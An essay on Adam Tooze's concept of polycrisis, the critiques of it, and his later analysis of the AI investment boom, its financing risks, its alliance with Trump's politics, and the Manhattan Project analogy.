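# Adam Tooze on polycrisis and artificial intelligence

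## What Tooze means by polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of different shocks that have no single cause and interact so that their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. Adam Tooze did not coin the word, but he did more than anyone to popularize it. Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University who has written books on the Nazi economy, the aftermath of the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. His daily newsletter, Chartbook, has more than 160,000 subscribers, according to Robert P. Baird's Guardian profile *The crisis whisperer* (2026). Artificial intelligence was not part of the idea when Tooze brought it to a wide public in 2022, but it has since become one of the main forces in his account of the world.

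### From Morin to Davos

Edgar Morin, a French theorist of complexity, first used the term "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker brought it into politics when he was president of the European Commission. Juncker gave *Speech by President Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Meeting* (2016) to a Greek business federation in Athens, two days before the British voted on leaving the European Union. He said he had often used the word for Europe's situation, but did not mention Morin. He listed security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum, and said these challenges had not only arrived together but also "feed each other".

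Tooze came across Juncker's phrase in 2017, while finishing *Crashed*, his history of the financial crisis. In *Polycrisis* (2022), a Chartbook post, he explained that he liked the prefix because it pointed to many different challenges without naming one as dominant. He adopted the word in *Shutdown* (2021), his book on the economic shock of Covid-19. There he contrasted this rather indeterminate European picture with an American one, of a national crisis centred on Donald Trump, and with the analysis of Chen Yixin, a leading thinker in the Chinese security apparatus. The term reached a wider public on 28 October 2022, when the Financial Times published his column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022). By the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos the following January, so many people were using it that Tooze thought it risked becoming a cliché.

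Tooze popularised the word "polycrisis" and gave it a theory of sorts, but he did not invent it, and he has not always been careful about the credit. In September 2025 he wrote in *Polycrisis revisited*, another Chartbook post, that he "coined" the phrase in 2022. But his 2022 column credits Juncker and Morin, and the 2025 post reprints an older passage in which he describes picking the idea up "off the intellectual sidewalk".

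### The argument of 2022

The best example in the column is the fall of a British government that autumn. A panic in the market for gilts, the British government's bonds, brought it down. Tooze traced the market's instability to the huge cost of energy subsidies and the Bank of England's decision to reduce the stock of bonds it had built up in response to the pandemic. The energy shock and the pandemic had thus both affected the price of government debt, although the panic looked like a simple case of investors disciplining a reckless borrower.

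For Tooze, a problem becomes a crisis when it strains people's ability to cope so badly that it threatens their identity. The shocks in a polycrisis start in different places, work in different ways and appear unrelated. But they interact, so together they are more overwhelming than they would be separately.

Tooze argues that in the 1970s, people of very different politics could still trace their worries to one source. A Eurocommunist could blame late capitalism, an ecologist too much growth, and a conservative too much entitlement. A single cause also implied a single sweeping remedy, such as social revolution or free markets. He thinks the crises since 2008 have made all such single-cause explanations implausible, and with them the hope of a single fix. He also rejects the idea that the present repeats the 1970s. World population has more than doubled since the early 1970s, and by 2022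 the world had a $90tn economy, 12,705 nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide emissions of 35bn tonnes a year.

Tooze argues that modern societies have got through crises by improvising. They have avoided several great depressions and nuclear war, and they have developed vaccines. But crisis management seldom addresses the underlying trends, so the better people cope, the more tension builds up. He calls the result a tightrope walk with no end.

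He asserts this last step more than he argues for it. The Bank of England's bonds do fit, since a remedy for one crisis became a source of anxiety in the next. In Chartbook he adds a little theory from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern risks arise largely from modern societies' own successes. But a vaccine does not obviously make the next virus worse, and avoiding a depression may leave a country better able to deal with later crises. The column gives no rule for telling which ways of coping lead to more trouble later.

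AI does not appear in it. Technology comes up mostly as a source of hope, in the form of vaccines and innovation that might yet bring the environmental crises under control. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and the financier George Soros soon applied the word "polycrisis" to AI, but Tooze based the concept on pandemic, war, energy, debt and climate.

### The crisis matrix

Tooze had tried to be more exact a few months before the column. In January 2022 he had drawn a diagram of the world's stresses, with arrows between them, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine it turned into what he called a tangled mess. So in *Defining polycrisis*, Tooze (2022) replaced the diagram with a table. He listed the large risks of the next six to eighteen months down the side and again across the top, and in each cell he entered his judgement of how the risk in that row would affect the risk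 in that column.

| Risk | Effect of the other risks on it | Its effect on the other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Most of them make it more likely | Makes a eurozone debt crisis more likely; lowers inflation |
| Inflation | Covid, recession and a debt crisis all tend to lower it | Drives several of them |
| Global hunger crisis | All the other major risks make it worse | Little |
| Nuclear escalation | Very little | Dramatically worsens several of them |

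Recession is the clearest case of a loop. A recession makes it harder for indebted eurozone governments to pay their creditors, which raises the risk of a sovereign debt crisis. A debt crisis would send deflationary pressure through Europe and deepen the recession. War, inflation and recession all make hunger worse, but hunger strikes mostly poor and powerless people in low-income countries, so Tooze expected it to have very little effect on the other crises. He read the table as a map of power as well as of risk: "Some people receive shocks. Others dish them out." He also conceded that the hunger row would look different if he had allowed for migration.

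Not everything in the table escalates. Tooze judged inflation to be self-calming because most of the shocks it might help set off would push prices down again, which inclined him to think inflation would be transitory. He called the exercise provisional and "highly debatable". He left some cells blank or marked them with a question mark, and he was sceptical of one of his own entries, that the climate crisis adds to inflation.

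A table like this makes assumptions explicit, so anyone who disagrees with Tooze about hunger can point to the relevant cell. But it leaves out the size of each effect, which largely determines what a feedback loop does. Suppose that a recession causes debt trouble, which deepens the recession by some fraction *r* of the original shock. The deeper recession then causes more debt trouble, and so on. The total, as a multiple of the original shock, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.1, the loop adds about 11 per cent to the original shock. If *r* is 0.9, it multiplies the shock by ten, and if *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit. Tooze's entries would be the same in all of these cases. The whole is also worse than the sum of the parts in each case, so even a weak interaction is enough for a polycrisis by his definition.

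The table also has no column for how governments and central banks respond. In one chain that worried Tooze, the collapse of Mario Draghi's coalition in Italy would help to send eurozone borrowing costs surging, and the European Central Bank would respond inadequately. The coalition did collapse in July 2022, but the central bank announced a new bond-buying backstop the same week, and no debt crisis followed. This does not refute Tooze, who said that he was not making a prophecy, but it does show that a plus sign in a cell does little to establish what will happen.

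### A stricter definition

In April 2022 Scott Janzwood and Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, published a stricter definition, which Tooze reproduced in full for his readers. It requires at least three interacting systemic risks, which are threats that arise within one natural, technological or social system and endanger the working of other systems. Together, the risks must be capable of setting off a "runaway failure" that spreads through the planet's ecosystems and societies and does catastrophic, irreversible damage to humanity's prospects.

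Tooze's polycrisis can be a bad decade from which most people recover, whereas the Cascade version requires irreversible harm. Juncker's Europe of 2016 and the gilt panic would almost certainly not meet that threshold. It brings the Cascade version close to the idea of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

The strict version has its own difficulty, because nobody can observe a potential for runaway failure. Researchers would have to estimate it from models of how the systems are coupled, and such estimates are uncertain. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon recognise this when they list deep uncertainty among the core properties of a polycrisis. Tooze has never claimed to offer a model. In the World Economic Forum's interview *This is why 'polycrisis' is a useful way of looking at the world* (2023), he said that the term has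 descriptive value "because it's arm-waving", a way of pointing out that a great deal is happening at once. He also called it therapeutic, since it gives people a name for what frightens them.

### "Just history"

The best-known objection came from Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who appeared with Tooze at Davos. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, *De-globalization or re-globalization* (2023), Ferguson lists a financial crisis, a populist backlash, a second cold war, a pandemic and a war in Eastern Europe, and concludes that "this is just history". He accepts that such events change the world economy but sees no need for a new word to describe them. He also dismisses talk of deglobalisation as a mirage that the trade data do not support.

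Tooze (2023) argues in *On deglobalisation and polycrisis* that a person cannot dismiss pandemics and wars as "just history" and also maintain that globalisation is carrying on as before. In his account, globalisation in the 1990s promised a new era of growth and convergence, a way out of history in the old, violent sense. Anyone who now treats such shocks as normal has admitted that the promise failed. Tooze adds that "just history" is itself a theory, because calling a set of shocks normal or abnormal requires some idea of which shocks to expect.

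This is a fair point against Ferguson's two claims taken together, although trade can keep growing after people lose the hopes they attached to it. It is much weaker evidence that the present is new, because disappointed expectations reflect what people believed, and the confident 1990s may have been the unusual decade. In the Davos interview, Tooze himself described the aftermath of the First World War as "a very different polycrisis from our current moment", which concedes to Ferguson that polycrises have happened before. Evidence that shocks now spread more easily from one system to another than they did in, say, 1919 or 1973 would settle the matter, but neither man produced any.

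The political scientist Daniel Drezner and the economics writer Noah Smith made a related criticism, stressing forces that push a disturbed system back towards balance. Tooze answered that the economy can also get stuck in a bad state, as Keynes thought it did in times of mass unemployment, and that growth has depended on repeated rescue. Economies sometimes correct themselves and sometimes get stuck, and the inflation entries in Tooze's own matrix describe the self-correction that Drezner and Smith had in mind.

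### Is capitalism the cause?

Marxist critics accept that the crises are real and connected, but object that the word hides what connects them. Thomas Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, contrasts a bad apples view, in which the crises are separate misfortunes that happen to aggravate one another, with a bad barrel view, in which capitalism produces them all. Palley holds the second view and attributes the first to Tooze. Palley counts six crises: economic instability, inequality, technology, the drift towards "proto-fascism", American militarism, and ecological catastrophe. The technology crisis is AI and robotics. Palley argues that innovation tends towards cutting jobs and weakening workers because capitalists control it, and that AI also gives governments and companies new power to watch people.

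In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Callum Cant (2025) asks who "we" are in Tooze's column, which defines a crisis by "our ability to cope" and "our identity". Cant concludes that "we" must be the state, because it has to be a collective body that can act on everyone's behalf and has an existence to protect. On this reading, the polycrisis is a set of connected crises as seen by a government that is affected by all of them. A reader who adopts this view asks how to stabilise the existing order but never whose interests it serves, and gets a mass of data instead of an explanation of where the crises came from.

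Tooze had answered the general charge before either paper appeared. In 2022 he wrote that serious Marxist theory had given up single-cause accounts of crisis by the 1960s, and he challenged Marxists to explain how China under the Communist Party became by far the most consequential driver of humanity's transformation of the planet. He thought a convincing answer would have to be a Marxist theory of complexity. *Capitalism, complexity and polycrisis*, a 2025 paper, attempts one, using the European Union as its example. In *On thinking in medias res*, a 2024 interview with the Shanghai Review of Books, Tooze granted that the concept of polycrisis was "somewhat facile conceptually" but refused to apologise for lacking a master theory. He said that anyone who believes they have figured the situation out is not experiencing polycrisis. In *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, a post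 from early 2025, he went further and called the concept "a weak theory", which he found useful because it reminds people how far events have outrun the theories they inherited.

Cant is right about the standpoint. In the September 2025 post, Tooze agrees that polycrisis is how the world looks to managers and technocrats who think it needs managing, and he counts himself among them. But Cant also maintains that the concept rules out any account of how the crises interact, and the matrix is such an account, though a crude one. Palley and Tooze disagree less than their two labels suggest. Both think the crises amplify one another, but they differ over whether they all have a single cause. Palley's list omits pandemics, the shock that made the word seem so relevant to Tooze. Palley allows that other crises may be added, but each addition needs its own argument that capitalism produced it. Tooze's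 theory has the opposite weakness. It treats its own vagueness as a virtue, which makes it hard to prove wrong and of little help to anyone deciding which crisis to tackle first.

### Hyper-agency

By September 2025 Tooze himself had doubts about the word. He wrote in *Polycrisis revisited* that it "no longer seems so apt" as a description of the general scene. He still found it useful for particular places, and pointed to regional emergencies he had covered over the years, including those in Haiti, Myanmar and the Horn of Africa. He also continued to use the idea afterwards. In February 2026 the Chinese business outlet Caixin ran a column in which he treated wild swings in the price of laboratory monkeys as a small example of the polycrisis.

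By then, Tooze saw a different kind of cause at work. "Crisis" began as a medical term for the turning point of a fever, and it still suggests an impersonal affliction. The word fits a virus or a bond market much better than it fits deliberate acts by identifiable people. "Netanyahu is not a pandemic," Tooze wrote, and he thought calling events in Gaza a "crisis", where others would say genocide or ethnic cleansing, was an obscene euphemism.

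Tooze calls the new condition hyper-agency, a situation in which a few powerful people seem to act free of the usual economic and political constraints. He introduced it in a lecture at the New School in New York in November 2024. In the post that followed, he listed three developments that together create a new potential for catastrophe: the environmental crisis, an arms race among several nuclear powers, and the extraordinary growth of oligarchic wealth, with Elon Musk's name in brackets. He saw hyper-agency as one of the forces driving that potential, and argued that the scale of modern technology and growth gives small elites enormous power.

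Tooze describes this as weightlessness. In 2022 the bond market had brought down a British government within weeks. In 2025 financial commentators kept asking when investors in American government debt would punish Trump in the same way, but they did not. Tooze admitted that a sell-off would almost be a relief, because it would prove that gravity still worked and let people like him go back to talking about deficits and balance sheets. But the lack of a crash by September cannot show whether Trump has escaped constraint or the reaction is only delayed, since the market could still react in December. Tooze is also wary of explaining everything by personalities. He points out that "Trump" is also shorthand for money, connections and the people Trump represents, which leads back to social forces and perhaps to polycrisis.

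Tooze saw AI as part of the reason why gravity seemed to have failed. He borrowed Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett's observation that AI lets chief executives look past present damage to a future of hyper-growth, which helps explain why American business kept so quiet. That silence suited both sides of what he called, the same year, an alliance of convenience between Trump's MAGA movement and the largest cloud and data-centre companies.

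## Financial data: the AI boom as an economic and political shock

Tooze described that alliance in *Malign coincidence*, a Chartbook post of September 2025. Silicon Valley's leaders were flocking to Trump despite its liberal reputation. Tooze explains this by the speed and scale of "hyperscaling", the construction of enormous data centres to train and run AI, because he thinks ideology and personal greed are too weak to explain it. The companies that matter most in his account are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, with Nvidia supplying the chips. He treats Trump's louder supporters in the industry, such as the software company Palantir, as minor players.

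### Two projects with one deadline

According to Tooze, executives at the hyperscalers believe that a contest to control a world-changing technology will be over within a few years. They have money, and they need Washington to keep regulators and courts out of their way. Trump's circle wants to remake American institutions within his second term and then pass power to Vice President JD Vance. The two groups share little besides the belief that the long-term future "will be defined between now and 2028".

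People with that deadline do not worry much about damage that appears in five or ten years. So the companies do not seriously resist when the administration dismantles parts of the state, changes tariffs erratically or restricts the visas they use to recruit engineers. In return, the boom gives Trump back the business optimism that the April 2025 tariffs had spoiled, and that optimism keeps other elites complacent.

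Tooze infers these motives from what the companies do, but more ordinary motives would produce the same behaviour. He mentions several, including tax cuts and an administration with no commitment to antitrust law. Companies outside the AI race also kept quiet, so a shared deadline cannot fully explain the silence. For those companies, he argues instead that AI distracts executives from Trump.

He calls the alliance a coincidence because he thinks neither project produced the other or deeply depends on it. Trump first won the presidency in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. In Tooze's account, the technology companies grasped the scale of the AI race in about 2023, could not tell who would win the 2024 election, and hedged by opening up to the right. If the Democrats had won, the companies would presumably have kept building. The separate origins fit his idea of a polycrisis. They also mean the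 two sides could split, whereas two effects of a single cause would tend to rise and fall together.

### The size of the boom

Tooze wrote in 2025 that the hyperscalers had plenty of their own money and that more would pour in if they needed it. They soon needed outside money, a change that Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates to late 2025. Until then, the major AI companies had paid for almost all their investment out of retained earnings, which insulated the boom from the credit markets.

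In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects $10.3tn of American AI investment between 2025 and 2032. He estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41bn, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects 183 gigawatts of capacity to open by 2032, which would cost about $7.5tn at that price. Most of the remaining investment would go to projects that open later. The total averages 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the American canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms took. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97bn in 2020 to more than $400bn in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800bn in 2026 and to exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

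The $10.3tn is a projection, and companies can cancel projects. Even past spending is hard to measure, so economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have to infer it from proxies such as the hyperscalers' total capital spending.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures also cast some doubt on Tooze's claim that the hyperscalers "don't care about anything five years hence". Another 118 gigawatts are due to open after 2032, and much of the financing rests on long leases, so lenders will need working courts and solvent tenants well into the 2030s. But many of the leases contain exit clauses, according to *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Tenants with these clauses can plan less far ahead than their lenders.

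The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the building boom has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Other figures suggest a much larger effect. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025* reports an earlier calculation by Furman, in which data-centre investment accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that without data centres "we'd basically be in a recession right now".

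Much of the gap comes from imports. If a company spends $100bn on a data centre and $75bn of that buys foreign equipment, investment rises by $100bn but GDP rises by only $25bn. Furman finds that most of the money goes abroad. Some of the workers and capital would also otherwise have been used elsewhere. Tooze shared a Wall Street Journal article on this point in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), one of his regular lists of links. Private data-centre construction in the first seven months of 2026 was about $9bn higher than a year earlier, while all other private construction was about $46bn lower. The article does not establish that one caused the other, and Tooze added no comment, so its claims should not be attributed to him.

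Furman's estimate counts against the idea that AI has kept the American economy afloat. It weakens Tooze's political argument less, because that argument concerns the mood of investors and executives, who watch share prices more closely than the national accounts. A crash could also be large even if AI contributes little to GDP, because it would do much of its damage through wealth and debt.

### If AI shares fell

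Tooze wrote about that exposure in *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI* (July 2026), a post for the 250th anniversary of the United States. The fifth of Americans with the lowest incomes now hold 15 per cent of their small wealth in shares, double the proportion in 1998, while the top 1 per cent hold at least half of theirs in shares. The companies have also sold bonds to a broad range of investors, and Tooze sees "massive amounts of circular financing" at the core of the boom.

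Suppose a chip maker buys a $10bn stake in an AI company, which promises to spend $10bn on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can then record revenue that began as its own money. This is an ordinary investment if the AI company finds enough paying users, but otherwise the chip maker loses both the value of its stake and the future orders.

If American share prices fell by 20 per cent, led by AI companies, households would lose about 40 per cent of a year's disposable income on paper, because they own shares worth very roughly twice that income. If they then cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 1.2 per cent of disposable income. Good data support the figure for shareholdings, but the three cents is an assumption. It may be too high here, because the rich own most of the shares and can absorb losses without spending much less.

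The fall would next hit the bond market. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds that year, over twice the 2025 figure and about 8 per cent of all issuance by investment-grade companies, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank also put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4tn. That figure covers existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not a forecast of losses. The Bank was worried that the financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one place could spread to others.

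Lower share prices shrink the cushion that protects a company's lenders, who then demand higher interest. The BIS economists find that corporate borrowing costs tend to rise when shares fall, and that investors already see slightly more risk in lending to AI companies. But they note that stock and credit markets rarely fall sharply together, with 2008 and March 2020 as the main precedents. A general credit freeze after an AI crash is therefore a conjecture. The hyperscalers have large established businesses, but the construction contractors that depend on them have much weaker finances. Private lending funds are also vulnerable, since they have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios.

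Opinions differ on how much this matters. In January 2026 a BIS bulletin called the risks to financial stability moderate, although share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates the effects of lower wealth and lower investment but finds fragile financing "a lot harder to assess".

Governments would collect less tax and face demands for relief. They have little room to provide it. Rich countries' budget deficits, excluding interest and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 per cent of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1 per cent over the previous two decades. The effect on their borrowing costs is less clear. In many recessions investors move into government bonds and central banks cut interest rates, which makes public borrowing cheaper. Trouble could also start in government debt and spread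 to AI. In September 2026 yields on American government bonds jumped above 5 per cent, and a Financial Times column in the same list of Tooze's links warned that funds with losses might have to sell unrelated assets, including technology shares.

The last step, from the markets back to politics, has the least evidence. If the boom keeps elites quiet, as Tooze argues, a crash should make them more willing to criticise Trump, but they might instead ask the White House for help.

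### Labour's share of income

In the July post, Tooze asked what would have to happen for investors to be right about AI. He answered with a BIS chart of a scenario in which labour's share of income falls to 20 per cent over the next forty years. He called the scenario extreme, but said that investors, in effect, "are wagering" trillions of dollars on it.

The figure of 20 per cent comes from the chart, which runs to 2060. The accompanying text says only that labour's share "falls towards zero" if AI becomes transformative. The chart comes from a simulation of an economy made up of many tasks, a growing proportion of which AI can take over. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and the two groups spend different fractions of their income. Companies automate further tasks only when they expect a profit. The economists set the starting conditions to match existing data, then varied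 how much AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer spending. They give no probabilities for the four results.

| Scenario | Growth of output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 per cent a year | Higher than under a demand bottleneck |
| Limited productivity boost | Moves permanently higher by a fixed margin | Higher than under a demand bottleneck |
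| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below the old trend | Falls, but less than with transformative AI |

Total wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose that labour starts with 60 per cent of income and ends with 20 per cent in 2060. If output grows at 2 per cent a year, it nearly doubles by then, and total wages fall by about a third. At 5 per cent, output grows more than fivefold and total wages rise by about 75 per cent, although the owners of capital gain far more. In the transformative scenario growth accelerates, so workers could become richer while losing much of their economic power. Tooze is right to find that loss of power alarming, but it is a different danger from mass poverty.

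It is also doubtful that investors are betting on this outcome in particular. High share prices require large profits from AI, but AI companies could earn them by taking business from other companies or by making workers more productive. In the demand bottleneck, automation is eventually self-defeating because displaced workers stop buying what the machines produce. According to a Reuters columnist, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard instead expects AI to help most workers do their jobs and the wage share to rise. As of June 2026, the BIS economists had not seen large-scale job losses from AI.

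### Electricity and climate

In 2025, Tooze thought electricity might be the most important practical strain on the alliance. He saw no business sense in Trump's hostility to renewable energy, but expected it only to "raise costs at the margin". He added that Trump had opened the way for AI projects in the Gulf, where energy was plentiful.

He is probably right about price. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power for a year would spend about $0.7bn on electricity at $80 a megawatt-hour. The same campus contains about $28bn of computing equipment by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, and that equipment loses $5.6bn of its value each year if it lasts five years. But if the equipment stands idle for two months waiting for a grid connection, the company loses about $0.9bn, more than it would lose if electricity doubled in price for a year. Blocking wind and solar projects could therefore hurt the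 hyperscalers mainly by making power scarce, and the BIS economists report growing shortages of electricity and grid equipment.

The Gulf became a riskier alternative within months. The war in Iran that began in February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, and by late March it had severely damaged more than 40 energy facilities in nine Middle Eastern countries. It also cut supplies of helium from Qatar, which chip makers need for cleaning and cooling, although some large Asian manufacturers had enough in stock to avoid immediate trouble. The war's threat to AI through helium supplies is a better example of polycrisis than anything in the 2025 post.

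"At the margin" also refers only to the companies' costs, and Tooze did not discuss emissions. If all 183 gigawatts ran continuously, they would use as much electricity as about 155 million average American households, more than the country has. Generating it all from gas, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, would release about 640 million tonnes a year, nearly 2 per cent of the 35bn tonnes of world emissions Tooze cited in 2022. The real figure should be lower, because other sources will provide some of the power and companies may not build everything they plan.

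### Four outcomes

Tooze ended *Malign coincidence* with a two-by-two grid in which MAGA prevails or fails and AI delivers or deflates. He left the four boxes unlabelled, but asked whether MAGA and AI could stay allied if both succeeded, and what a Democratic comeback would look like after a failed AI boom. He thought the answers might begin to emerge in 2026.

Tooze named the midterm elections and the succession to Vance as political risks. The November 2026 midterms could change control of Congress, but they could not settle whether MAGA lasts, because Trump's term runs until January 2029 and the succession remains open. In July 2026, AI companies were still getting much of what they wanted from Washington. Tooze saw the Pentagon step in when it feared that a new model threatened national security, but he saw no serious attempt to regulate or guide the technology.

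AI can become very capable without earning its investors a good return. The evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Profits were less certain. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reported in Chinese that the Bank of England had noted that same month a sharp fall in shares on worries about AI companies' prospects. The Bank thought prices still looked high by some measures and depended on future profits.

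Investors have lost money on working technologies before. The BIS economists cite canals, Britain's railways, electrification in the 1920s and the internet, all real breakthroughs that attracted more capital than their returns justified. Slok (2026) reads the history more hopefully, arguing that demand for such infrastructure tends to outgrow supply. But investors who build too early can go bankrupt before the demand arrives.

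Data on investment and borrowing are good evidence of who would lose money in a crash, but much weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer companies' expectations of AI from their spending. The implied addition to GDP growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Even a precise estimate would measure only expectations, and competition can push spending beyond what those expectations justify. A company that thinks only a few companies will survive may keep building because it is afraid to stop, even if its hopes for the technology are modest.

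## Historical comparison: the atomic bomb, the Cold War and China

The AI race invites comparison with the race to build the atomic bomb because nobody dares to leave it. People have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but nuclear weapons seem to have become the most common comparison, as Rebecca Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

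Tooze rejected the comparison in a Financial Times column of 2 October 2026, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also ran in Arabic. The next day he published *Against historic normalization* (2026), a Chartbook post that extends his objection to historical analogies in general.

### Why AI is not the Manhattan Project

Tooze understands the appeal of comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. In the usual story, the best scientists of a generation helped to win a war against fascism, and men like J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the moral dilemmas seriously. Tooze thinks the comparison is unhelpful because it makes AI sound urgent, tragic and reassuring at once.

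He starts with destructive power, and says the bombs of 1945 could destroy a city but not a civilisation, let alone humanity. The kind of catastrophe people in Silicon Valley now discuss became possible only in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb. The first hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. For that era, Tooze recommends Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr Strangelove*, in which a rogue American general launches an attack that sets off a Soviet doomsday machine.

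The history is less clear-cut. Edward Teller was already working on a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war, and some physicists worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations persuaded them otherwise. Roberto Tallarita (2026) says in *Why would anyone build it?* that the scientists knew their work could wipe out humanity. The first hydrogen device came only seven years after Hiroshima, so someone who compares today's AI with the bomb of 1945 may mean that worse will follow.

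For Tooze, the main difference is political economy. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5tn, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the spending would continue, but the state was in charge. Tooze considers the Manhattan Project the model of technocratic industrial policy and the start of "big science" at publicly funded universities, a system that the Trump administration and Elon Musk now oppose.

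AI came out of search engines and advertising algorithms after research spending had shifted from government to business, and it now depends on Wall Street. So the leading figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers and officials as before. Tooze suggests that even Kubrick could not have imagined missile makers arguing with Wall Street over nuclear safety.

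The figures support him. Prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so $5.5tn then is about $11tn now. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for American AI investment is close to that, but covers eight years instead of fifty-seven. The economy is much larger than it was for most of the Cold War, but private investors have never paid for a technology on this scale while its makers warned that it might be catastrophic.

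Tooze had used the bomb analogy three months earlier. In *Alien v. Predator*, he describes a panel in Beijing where Chinese science students asked how such an empowering technology could also be so threatening. He first answered with Marx, which drew blank stares, and then turned to Oppenheimer. He said people were pushing ahead with AI, as they had with the bomb, although it might transform the world and they could not calculate the consequences. He limited the likeness to this "very general sense" and then contrasted Musk with Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer who later worked for the United States. He argued that von Braun and Oppenheimer chose to work through the state and helped to build it, whereas AI engineers work for private money and "the giant unfettered egos of tech entrepreneurs".

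He also conceded that the contrast is not absolute, since private firms worked on the Manhattan Project and public money helped build Silicon Valley. The July version is better because it keeps both the point about ownership and what the two cases share, a gamble whose consequences nobody can calculate.

### The comfort of history

In the Chartbook post, Tooze argues that people who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending. For example, fascism lost, and the West managed the nuclear arms race and won the Cold War. Similarly, an interregnum implies that a new order will follow, and if countries get stuck at middle incomes, China's growth must eventually stop. He thinks these stories reassure people partly because nobody states the reassurance, and he notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima.

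Tooze is right not to take reassurance from the absence of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 92 per cent. Making the annual risk ten times smaller only about doubles the chance of avoiding war, so eighty years without one is weak evidence that anyone had the danger under control.

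Not every historical analogy is comforting. Spectre's *"Bidenomics" in the International Context* compares the rivalry between the United States and China with the years before the First World War. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project as a warning to AI developers, arguing that scientists have considerable influence and therefore responsibility. A comforting comparison can also be correct. Someone who hopes for an AI treaty because nuclear treaties worked may be wrong, but showing that requires examining how those treaties worked.

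Tooze also proposes an analogy, a mixture of *Dr Strangelove*, the financier Gordon Gekko from *Wall Street*, and *The Big Short*, a film about the crash of 2008. Governments rescued the banks at the end of that crash, which is fairly reassuring for shareholders.

Historical precedents can show that something is possible and suggest what to look for, but they are a much weaker basis for estimating how likely it is. There was only one Manhattan Project, and we cannot tell from a single case which of its features mattered.

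### What it would cost to stop

Tooze passes on an observation by his colleague Esteban Actis that a decision to wind down the Manhattan Project "would not have caused a massive stock market crash". Actis had gone further on X, writing that the American economy would collapse if the AI boom stopped, and that nobody therefore has any incentive to slow down.

The part about the 1940s is true. The Manhattan Project cost about $2bn, when the American economy produced more than $200bn a year. The government paid for it and kept it secret, so investors could not have priced it into shares. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, accepted a profit of one dollar.

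The half about AI is harder to assess, because neither man estimates the cost or specifies what would stop. If governments banned only the training of more powerful models, companies could still sell their existing models, and the data centres would still be useful. Halting data-centre construction would do far more damage to chip makers, building contractors and their lenders. Even then, "collapse" is probably too strong a word if Furman is right that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. But share prices depend on the profits investors expect from future models, so even the narrower ban could cause a severe fall. Tooze's version of the claim, which mentions only the stock market, is therefore easier to defend than Actis's.

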